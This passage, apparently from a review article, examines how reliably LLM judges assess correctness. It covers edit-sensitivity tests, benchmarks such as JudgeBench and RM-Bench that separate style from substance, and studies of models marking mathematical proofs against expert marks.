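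*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing judges, measured invariance and sensitivity in more recent models. The judge had to decide whether an answer and its working were correct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 Luna was right about 96% of the original answers and changed its verdict after only 0.7% of harmless edits, but it detected only 41% of the harmful edits written by Qwen3.8-Max and 55% of those written by Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 98% of the original answers and detected 49% and 68% of the harmful edits, respectively. The small Gemma 3 4B was right about 90% of the original answers but detected only 9% to 10% of the harmful edits. A judge that accepts almost every answer could get such scores if most of the original answers were correct.

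These figures may understate how well the judges assess correctness, because an edit can make an answer worse without making it wrong. The tool's harmful edits include breaking a formatting requirement, removing the last part of an answer and adding an unsupported claim. A judge asked about correctness could reasonably accept a solution that reaches the right total and then adds an unsupported remark about prices. Hassell and colleagues give only a combined figure for GSM8K, so the judges' sensitivity to wrong steps or wrong totals alone is unknown. On MT-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed every formatting violation but was much better at noticing when an answer failed to meet a new requirement in the question.

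The measured sensitivity also depends on which model writes the edits. Switching between Qwen and Kimi changed it by 7.5 percentage points on average, but changed how often judges reacted to harmless edits by only 0.5 points. Two models can paraphrase an answer about equally well but differ in how obvious they make an error.

Other researchers vary the amount of error to test how closely scores follow it. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) inserted increasing amounts of factual error into open-ended answers. LLM judges gave lower scores as the errors increased, but their scores generally followed the amount of error less closely than scores from other automatic fact-checking methods did. A judge may therefore detect that an answer contains errors without distinguishing well between a few and many.

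Another test keeps the answer and reverses the criterion, for example from "tells the patient to see a doctor" to "does not tell the patient to see a doctor". An answer that met the first criterion must fail the second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubrics unrelated to the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, tried this on 1,000 health conversations. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answer and 32.2% when LLaMA had. A judge that approves good-looking answers regardless of the rubric would produce this pattern. But a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them only informally, so some of the failures may come from criteria that weren't true opposites.

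### Correct answers with wrong explanations

None of these tests isolates cases where the final answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, as when someone strikes out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) created such cases in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They told a model to answer a question correctly but explain the answer falsely, and not to hint that the explanation was false. Their sample explanation for 2 + 2 = 4 is that adding two and two gives five "due to carrying the extra unit". They then showed the response to the same model in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was correct but the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

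Ten models said yes in 79% of cases on average. Since a random yes or no would be right half the time, the researchers rescale the result so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.58$$

GPT-4o recognized all of its own false explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 93%, Claude Opus 4.5 67%, and GPT-5 only 47%, which is about the same as guessing. Lack of knowledge explains few of these failures, because the researchers excluded multiple-choice questions that the model had answered wrongly in its normal role.

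The ranking of the models is of limited use because "yes" is the passing response in this test, so a model that agrees with whatever the question suggests will get a perfect score. The study's companion test, which asks the evaluator to confirm that a correct answer and its reasoning are both correct, has the same problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated the tendency to agree from real recognition. A fairer test would ask the same question about an equal mix of sound and false explanations, so that a model that always says yes would fail on half of them.

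A low score is also ambiguous, because the researchers checked whether the models had followed the required format but not whether the explanations were false. GPT-5 may have failed to notice its own bad reasoning, or it may have written mostly sound explanations and then correctly declined to call them wrong. Using the same model to write and judge the explanations makes this worse, because a model that misunderstands a concept may write a false explanation by accident, or fail to write one when it tries, and then judge the result with the same misunderstanding.

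In another test, the explanation had to leave out a step the conclusion needed. The models recognized only 46% of their own incomplete explanations, slightly worse than chance. Some of these failures may come from flaws in the test, since it is hard to say when an explanation is incomplete. In the prompt's example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. This is sufficient, because every number from 4 to 24 that isn't prime is divisible by 2 or 3, but Mancoridis and Hitzig say a full justification would also have to rule out other divisors, such as 5. An evaluator that worked this out would say that nothing was missing and be marked wrong.

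## Benchmarks in which the wrong answer can be the better presented one

Editing experiments show how a judge reacts to changes in an answer, while benchmarks measure how often it is right. A benchmark is a fixed set of answer pairs for which researchers know the better answer. In many benchmarks, the better answer also tends to look better, so a judge can score well on form alone. LLMBar, JudgeBench and RM-Bench remove or reverse this difference in presentation.

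### How the three benchmarks work

Each of LLMBar's 419 pairs contains one response that follows an instruction and one that doesn't, though the second may have a more engaging tone or some other attractive quality. In the "neighbor" pairs, the failing response answers a similar but different instruction. If a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the failing response might be a well-organized guide to cooking pasta at high altitude. Everything in the guide could be true, so LLMBar tests whether a judge notices that a response misses the task, not whether it can detect false claims.

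JudgeBench tests correctness by pairing a right answer with a wrong one to the same difficult question, both taken from several attempts by one model. The main set has 350 pairs written by GPT-4o: 143 on expert knowledge, 98 on logic puzzles, 67 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Because the same model wrote both answers, the wrong one isn't usually better or worse presented, so form should be of little help to a judge in choosing between them.

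In a third of RM-Bench's pairs, the wrong answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted than the right one. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong answer, which often differ only by a subtle error. On safety prompts, the right answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. Each answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt.

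| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed, plain text | Wrong answer: detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Wrong answer more elaborate |
| **Right answer: detailed, plain text** | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
| **Right answer: detailed, markdown** | Right answer more elaborate | Right answer more elaborate | Same style |

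A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would be right on the three pairs below the diagonal and wrong on the three above it, and would have to guess on the diagonal. A judge that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three groups.

The scores reported when JudgeBench and RM-Bench appeared in 2024 are now only of historical interest. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. Leading reward models averaged 46.6% on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

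### RM-Bench with current judges

*JEV-as-a-Judge*, a September 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University, tested when a cheap, fast judge can replace an expensive one. The cheap judge is JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. The expensive one is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reasoned briefly before each verdict and cost 277 times as much. Each judge made 9,000 judgments, comparing all nine answer pairs for each of 500 RM-Bench prompts in both orders. The researchers told both to put correctness first and not to prefer an answer merely for its length or confident style. They also tested the reward model Skywork and Laya English, a small open model that works like JEV. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each chose the right answer.

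| Judge | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.3 | 91.8 | 90.1 |
| JEV | 89.4 | 85.4 | 76.6 |
| Skywork | 91.9 | 87.3 | 70.6 |
| Laya English | 61.7 | 47.1 | 34.2 |

Skywork has the highest score in the first column, so a benchmark with only that kind of pair would rank it above GPT-6. But its accuracy falls by 21 points when the wrong answer is more elaborate. Laya English doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the styles match, and it usually picks the wrong answer when that answer is more elaborate, so it responds more to style than to content.

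On average, GPT-6 was almost equally accurate whichever answer was more elaborate, but the study's detailed results show a difference between types of question. These figures come from judging each pair of answers in only one order.

| Type of question | JEV: right answer more elaborate | JEV: wrong answer more elaborate | GPT-6: right answer more elaborate | GPT-6: wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
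| Chat | 95.0 | 68.2 | 84.9 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 86.3 | 73.2 | 95.0 | 96.6 |
| Code | 76.9 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| Harmful requests | 97.8 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| Harmless requests | 89.0 | 80.4 | 88.6 | 90.0 |

On chat questions, GPT-6 was 7.5 points less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On the other four types it was slightly more accurate, which canceled the effect in the average, so its overall score doesn't prove that it ignores style everywhere. The chat figures come from 106 prompts, so part of the gap may be chance. JEV's accuracy also varied most on chat, by 27 points. It hardly varied on harmful requests, probably because a judge can easily see whether an answer refuses.

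Among pairs on which JEV was at least 90% confident, it also made mistakes more often when style was misleading. Its error rate was 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate.

The three styles differ in more than form, because the detailed answers explain more than the concise ones. Adding markdown to a detailed answer comes closer to changing only its form.

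### Verdicts a judge can read and verdicts it must derive

The same study tested judges on 1,500 RewardBench pairs and on the 350 main JudgeBench pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of these judges.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | 71.7 |
| Skywork | 94.0 | 71.1 |
| JEV | 92.5 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 |
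| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 88.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 |

The judges' RewardBench scores are all within about five points of each other, but their JudgeBench scores differ by up to 29 points. GPT-4.1 mini scores nearly as high as GPT-6 on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, it chose the right answer whichever answer was shown first for only 52.3% of pairs, compared with 92.9% for GPT-6 and the 25% expected from random guessing.

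*JEV-as-a-Judge* explains such gaps by distinguishing verdicts that a judge can read directly from the text from verdicts it must derive. If a source gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and an answer gives 1942, the judge only has to compare the dates. But to tell which of two reasonable-looking programs fails on certain inputs, it has to trace what they do.

JEV scored within about two points above or below GPT-6 when judging chat quality, whether to refuse a request, and whether supplied evidence supports an answer. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. The gap also varied within programming. Both judges were right at least 99% of the time on RewardBench's programming pairs, where the bugs are visible in the text, but on JudgeBench's, JEV was right 76.2% of the time and GPT-6 97.6%.

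The distinction is useful but not clear-cut. Expert knowledge often requires recalling a fact rather than deriving one. JEV also trailed GPT-6 by 18 points on LLMBar's neighbor pairs, although a judge can see from the text that a response answers a different instruction. The grouping by skill was exploratory, and the verdicts that judges must derive are often simply harder. When all 13 other language models in the study judged an item correctly, JEV and GPT-6 were both right more than 99% of the time. JEV fell behind on items that several of the others got wrong. The study can't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning before the verdict, because the judges also differ in size and in how much they reason.

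A preference for long answers doesn't explain the gap. In the 181 JudgeBench pairs whose answers differ clearly in length, the longer answer is the right one 49.7% of the time. JEV chose the longer answer in 45.9% of these pairs and GPT-6 in 50.8%.

Faulty labels don't explain the gap either. A member of the research team reviewed every JudgeBench pair that either judge had got wrong, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. A language model did a second review, and an author settled the disagreements. The final human decisions agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 pairs where the judges differed, and with JEV on one.

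The review also suggests that the strongest judges have little left to gain on JudgeBench. GPT-6 made 24 errors according to the labels. The human reviewers confirmed five, agreed with GPT-6 on two, and found no clear winner in the other 17. But the reviewers belonged to the research team. They also checked seven pairs on which both judges had matched the label and found no clear winner in two, so some of the pairs that GPT-6 supposedly judged correctly may be doubtful too.

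Since length and authorship are of so little help in picking the correct answer on JudgeBench, GPT-6's score of 93.1% is strong evidence that it responds to substance, but weaker evidence that it checks reasoning. A judge could reach the same score by solving each question itself and choosing the answer that matched its own, as in the solve-then-compare model, without examining any of the reasoning steps.

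### Longer answers without a reference

In pairwise tests, the judge has to pick the better of two answers. In practice, it often gets only one answer and no reference. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this case with 200 answers to general questions from HaluEval, a collection of answers with and without invented information. Each was 20 to 400 words long. Human annotators had found false or invented claims in half of them. The judges had to decide whether each answer contained such claims, without searching the web.

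JEV agreed with the annotators on 53.5% of the answers, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%. Guessing would give 50%. The judges nevertheless assigned their verdicts average probabilities of 0.91 to 0.96. On 400 summaries that they could compare with the source documents, all three agreed with the labels about 69% to 70% of the time. The two sets contain different material, so the difference in agreement doesn't show how much the documents helped.

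The researchers conclude that no judge they tested is usable on prose without a reference. They didn't run GPT-6 on these answers, so the result doesn't cover the strongest judge in the study. The result also depends on the annotators' labels, which the human review didn't cover.

A simple limit shows how much wrong labels could explain. Correcting a label can improve a judge's score only on that answer, so if a share $e$ of the labels is wrong:

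$$\text{true accuracy} \leq \text{agreement with the labels} + e$$

For GPT-5.4 to be right on 90% of the answers, at least 34% of the labels would have to be wrong. That minimum assumes that every wrong label falls on an answer GPT-5.4 judged correctly. If the wrong labels were unrelated to its mistakes, 42.5% of the labels would have to be wrong, which would make them nearly random.

On a different set of 240 short HaluEval answers, the human review changed 28 labels, or about 12%. The review mainly covered answers where a judge had disagreed with the label, so the true error rate may be higher. If 12% of the labels on the longer answers were wrong, GPT-5.4's true accuracy would be at most 68%, or about 58% if the label errors were unrelated to the model's own errors. Label noise could therefore make these judges look somewhat worse than they are, but it would have to be extreme to make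 a good judge score this low.

### Human votes and correct answers rank judges differently

Norman and colleagues, whose audit of 21 judges also covered length, compared the judges' verdicts with the human votes in MT-bench and the correctness labels in JudgeBench. Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, calculated as follows:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the judge and the labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them gives each verdict. If answer A is preferred half the time by both the judge and the labels, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.6$. If instead 90% of a set of answers are correct and the judge accepts 90%, chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so an observed agreement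 of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. The open model Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A company that chose its judge by agreement with human votes could therefore pick one that is poor at recognizing correct answers.

The judges may differ in quality more than their narrow range of scores on MT-bench suggests, because the human voters often disagreed with each other and no judge can match such inconsistent votes closely. With scores this close, small differences can also move a judge many places up or down the ranking.

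Norman and colleagues emphasize that simple agreement on MT-bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute this gap to chance, but ties seem to explain part of it, because the researchers left ties out of the agreement figure but apparently included them in kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 84.9% of the votes and had a kappa of 0.51. If the votes were evenly split between two answers with no ties, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

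Even on JudgeBench, a judge's score depends heavily on how researchers run the judge. The table compares three judges' accuracy in the two studies, which used the same 350 pairs.

| Judge | *JEV-as-a-Judge* | Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 96.4% |

Each score differs by about nine or ten points between the studies, and not always in the same direction. The studies used different instructions and allowed different amounts of reasoning, either of which could be the cause. A JudgeBench score therefore applies to a model with a particular setup and may not hold for the same model in another product.

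### Informative answers that the image contradicts

When a question is about an image, a judge can check the answers against it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that judges often choose the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly said that the image doesn't show the name, while the second gave an invented name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge preferred the second answer, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

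The researchers used pairs of answers that people had already voted on. GPT-4o, without seeing the image, picked the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one richer in explanation, facts or context. The researchers then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where they had preferred the less informative one.

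On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points higher when the more informative answer was better than when it was worse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 41 points. People had preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. Combined with GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.5%, this implies that it was right about 85% of the time on the first kind of pair and about 26% of the time on the second. Its overall accuracy is as high as it is mainly because the first kind is more common. When the researchers made the two kinds equally common, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

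Length explains only part of this. After the researchers equalized the answers' lengths, the difference was still 45 points for GPT-4o and 34 for Gemini. Removing the image reduced GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only one point. Images mattered more in the pairs where people had preferred the less informative answer, as one would expect if the judge needs the image to find the false detail.

The study probably overstates how often judges prefer false information. It treats the human choice as correct, but people may prefer a less informative answer because it is clearer or more direct. If people usually prefer the more informative answer, careless votes will make up a larger share of the cases where they chose the less informative one. Judges were also told to consider helpfulness, depth and detail as well as accuracy, so choosing the more informative answer partly followed their instructions.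 The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. When Cai and colleagues added explanations to answers about images, the judgments of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

### Whether form can predict the labels

A high score is good evidence that a judge assesses substance only if the judge couldn't have reached that score from form alone. To check this, Chen and colleagues took surface-only predictors, the simple statistical models that reproduced many of MT-bench's votes, and tried them on other benchmarks. They trained the predictors on part of each benchmark and tested them on the rest. Random guessing would match 50% of the labels.

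| Benchmark | Labels matched by a surface-only predictor |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2, a newer version | 62.4% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 67.4% |

RewardBench shows how a correction for length can fail. Its designers tried to keep preferred answers no longer than rejected ones, so that a preference for length wouldn't help. As a result, a judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right on 59.7% of the pairs. The Carnegie Mellon sample of RewardBench didn't have this imbalance, probably because it mixed the benchmark's categories in different proportions.

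These percentages are a minimum, since a more powerful predictor might find more clues in the form. But a judge that matches over 90% of RewardBench's labels is far above 62.4%, so the surface features that Chen and colleagues measured can't explain its score. The useful clues also differ between benchmarks. In the only two cases where the researchers could test a predictor on a different set of labels, it did much worse than on the set it was trained on. A judge that hasn't learned which clues predict a particular benchmark's labels may therefore gain less from form than these figures suggest.

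RM-Bench is the hardest of the four to predict from form, and Chen and colleagues credit its combination of styles. But they used only 3,981 pairs, three times the benchmark's 1,327 prompts, which is too few to include all nine style combinations for every prompt. They may have compared only answers written in the same style. In that case, the 54.7% reflects only the clues that remain when style is matched.

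A different selection of pairs can make RM-Bench easy to predict. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and fitted weights to predict each benchmark's labels from those comparisons. On their 1,146 RM-Bench pairs, several judges' comparisons predicted the labels almost perfectly, which they attribute to clear differences in style. This could happen if the wrong answer was more elaborate in most of the selected pairs, because choosing the plainer answer would nearly always work. With all nine pairs for each prompt, a rule based only on these three styles can't be right more than 50% of the time.

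Chen and colleagues did not include JudgeBench in their audit. Answer length barely predicts its labels, but other features of form might.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, also tried to predict judges' verdicts from form. They gave judges two answers to a mathematics question and asked whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of four open models, including Llama 3.1 70B. The classifiers predicted 69% to 73% of the verdicts from sequences of parts of speech, such as noun followed by verb, and 71% to 76% from word frequencies.

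The result doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that judges largely ignore the reasoning. The four verdicts were probably not equally common. If a judge gave the verdict "both correct" 60% of the time, a classifier that always predicted that verdict would be right 60% of the time without looking at the answers. Form can also predict the verdicts of a perfect judge if correct answers tend to be written differently from wrong ones. A fairer test would compare how well the same features predict the judge's verdicts and the true labels. If they predicted the verdicts much better, that would suggest the judge relied on form more than the evidence justified.

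The same study found that judges tend to choose the stronger model's answer. When only the weaker model was right, judges often chose the right answer less than 20% of the time. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly. But questions that a strong model gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too, and a judge that makes the same mistake would choose the wrong answer however it was written.

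## Proofs, exams and explanations checked by experts or exact tests

A judge can mark many short answers by solving the question and comparing results. This doesn't work for a proof, because the question already states the conclusion and the judge has to decide whether the steps establish it.

A proof can look complete, use the right vocabulary and reach a true conclusion, yet fail because of one false step. For example, someone might argue that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$ because $n^2$ and $n$ are both even. The conclusion is true, but the reason given is false for $n=3$. A valid proof would rewrite the expression as $n(n+1)$, which is even because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. The two arguments are about equally long and fluent, so a judge has to check the steps to tell them apart.

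### How closely judges match expert marks

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had three models each write a proof for 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then marked them, either with no help or with a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each step. In the table, the error is the average gap between the judge's mark and the experts' mark, and the bias is the average amount by which the judge's mark exceeded the experts' mark.

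| Judge | Error, no help | Error, with solution and scheme | Bias, no help | Bias, with solution and scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 0.96 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.06 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.34 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.37 | +1.57 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 1.36 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.20 | +2.61 | +1.82 |

Without the marking scheme or the solution, every judge gave too many points. The scheme helped more than the solution. For o3, the error was 1.07 with the scheme alone and 1.33 with the solution alone.

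The researchers' best judge, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median mark. Its average error was 0.93 points. It gave at least two points too many to 10.8% of the proofs and at least two too few to 12.2%, so it erred about equally in both directions.

These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the experts used the same marking schemes as the judges. When o3 received a newly generated scheme instead, its error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. The experts could also consult an AI-written assessment before deciding on a mark, which may have brought their marks closer to a judge's.

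ProofGrader can still pick out good proofs. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and several judges each chose the one it judged best for each problem. Experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs and 2.48 for the choices of a judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect".

A judge without such aids can rank proofs fairly well and still give inaccurate marks. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark two sets of solutions. The first was 90 of its own solutions to problems shortlisted for the IMO, and the second was other models' solutions to problems from the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Its marks had a correlation of 0.60 with the human marks on the first set and 0.67 on the second, but its average errors were 1.76 and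 2.32 points. Giving every solution the average human mark would have produced smaller errors, of 1.68 and 1.87 points.

Gemini's marks were most accurate for solutions that deserved 5 or more. It tended to give too many points to worthless and partly correct ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that partial credit is harder to judge than correctness, because the judge has to know how far the attempted approach is from a full proof. Solving the problem by another method doesn't provide that information. They therefore built a judge that works in five steps:

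1. It groups known solutions by approach.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof it is marking.
3. It breaks that solution into its main ideas.
4. It divides the seven points among those ideas.
5. It marks the proof against the resulting scheme.

This judge agreed with the human marks more closely than the single-step version did.

### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started with correct proofs of the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserted errors that should cost a chosen number of points. This produced 48 flawed proofs, which two people marked. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

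$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two marks}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

The gap expected by chance is what we would see if each marker gave the same marks overall but assigned them to proofs at random. Because the gaps are squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one. As with ordinary kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

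The two human markers reached 0.76. No model that marked in the ordinary way reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even when given the solution and marking scheme. Without the solution and marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

The researchers also tried a method called MABGrader, in which the model first writes a defense of each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair one of these defenses is, favoring marks that look promising or that it has rarely examined. The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 ordinary grading attempts. Both methods used the solution and marking scheme.

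| Judge | Kappa, majority vote | Bias, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

With the majority vote, three of the four judges gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average, while DeepSeek was slightly too strict. MABGrader removed most of the excess for Gemini and Kimi but made Qwen too strict. The sample is small and all the proofs come from six problems, so the ranking of the models could easily change on another set.

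The flawed proofs were altered copies of correct ones, which makes them a hard test. A judge comparing one with the reference solution will find that most of it matches, and the proof loses points for the few places where it doesn't.

### Why weak proofs get too many points

A judge that gives weak proofs too many points may be responding to their form, but it may also just be marking inaccurately. The lowest mark is 0, so any error in marking a worthless proof adds points, just as any error in marking a perfect proof removes them. Even random errors will therefore make a judge look lenient on a set of mostly weak proofs.

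This could explain much of the leniency of the stronger judges in the study by Ma and colleagues. The experts' average mark was about 2.4 out of 7, so a judge that gave every proof the middle mark of 3.5 would have a bias of +1.1. Without help, o3 had a bias of +0.92 and GPT-5 of +1.03. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had biases of about +2.6, far more than always giving the middle mark would produce.

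The explanation also fits the planted errors less well, because Ospanov and colleagues chose the target marks at random. If those marks were spread evenly from 0 to 7, random grading mistakes would raise about as many marks as they lowered. Kimi's bias of +2.15 therefore suggests that it missed many of the errors or treated them as minor.

### University proofs that judges passed

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on more advanced mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses, and 48 experts marked them from 0 to 1. The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing mark of at least 0.9.

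Seven models then marked the proofs. Using the same kind of rubric as the experts, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The table shows the results with a stricter rubric, which penalized proofs for using advanced theorems without proving them.

| Judge | Failed proofs that the judge passed | Good proofs that the judge failed | Verdicts that matched the experts |
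|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% |

A judge that passed every proof would match the experts 67.7% of the time, so Llama's 74.9% is only a small improvement. All seven judges accepted bad proofs far more often than they rejected good ones.

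Some of these false acceptances are less serious than they sound. The experts gave 0.75 to a proof with one isolated mistake and 0.9 to a proof with a small omission, so a judge could accept a failed proof by treating a mistake as an omission. The rates don't distinguish these proofs from worthless ones.

The experts' marks also have flaws. One problem asked for a symmetric diagram built from convex polygons. An expert wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution was wrong because the construction was apparently impossible, yet gave it a mark of 0.75.

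Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges were too lenient in some fields and too strict in others. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, the scores Llama gave averaged 0.36 too high and Qwen's 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4's averaged 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3's 0.14 too low. The researchers attribute this to how judges treat different kinds of argument. But the models also wrote much better proofs in complex analysis than in combinatorics, so inaccurate marking alone would make scores too low in complex analysis and too high in combinatorics.

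### A false step that judges accepted

One QEDBench problem in abstract algebra asked for a proof of a false statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 supplied a proof that depended on the false claim that $K[x,y]$ is a principal ideal domain. Here $K[x,y]$ is the set of all polynomials in $x$ and $y$ with coefficients from a number system $K$, such as the fractions.

An ideal is a collection of polynomials that stays closed when you add two of its members or multiply a member by any polynomial. In a principal ideal domain, every ideal consists of the multiples of a single member. A short check shows that $K[x,y]$ doesn't have this property:

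1. Take all polynomials with no constant term, such as $x$, $y$ and $x^2+3xy$. Adding two of them, or multiplying one by any polynomial, never produces a constant term, so they form an ideal.
2. Suppose that all of them are multiples of one member, $g$. Then $g$ divides both $x$ and $y$.
3. The only polynomials that divide both are constants other than zero, so $g$ is such a constant.
4. But a nonzero constant has a constant term, so $g$ doesn't belong to the collection. No such $g$ exists.

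A proof that assumes the false claim can reach absurd results. In a principal ideal domain, any two elements whose only common factors are constants have multiples that add up to 1. For $x$ and $y$, this would mean that $ux+vy=1$ for some polynomials $u$ and $v$. Setting $x$ and $y$ to 0 then gives $0=1$.

The proof also includes the remark that $K[x,y]$ is "in fact, a unique factorization domain", meaning that its members factor in only one way, much as whole numbers factor into primes. The remark is true and sounds like expert knowledge, but it doesn't support the false claim, because unique factorization is the weaker property.

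The expert gave this proof 0. Nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs that relied on invented properties like this one to support the false statement. GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument "mathematically sound and well-structured".

The judges clearly failed to check a decisive step, but this doesn't prove that the presentation persuaded them. They were told to mark only by the rubric, which GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and experts had revised. If the rubric for this problem treated the statement as true, it would have steered the judges towards accepting a proof of it. The judges also had to return a score before writing any explanation. To find out whether the presentation mattered, researchers would have to test a plainly written version of the same false proof.

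### Evidence that presentation matters

Other mistakes were more clearly related to form. Some models returned only the problem statement followed by an error message instead of a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of these responses 0.25 or 0.5, and in one case it explained that the credit was for including the problem and for formatting. It also gave 0.25 to a coherent proof of an unrelated theorem. The experts gave all of these responses 0, although GPT-5.2 Pro's scores for them were also too low to pass.

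Gonzalez and colleagues also measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematical symbols. Qwen and Llama gave higher scores to proofs with denser notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, while GPT-5.2 Pro showed no clear relationship. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores. It may not be a bias, because the researchers did not control for the proofs' real quality. If better proofs contain more notation, an accurate judge would also give denser proofs higher scores.

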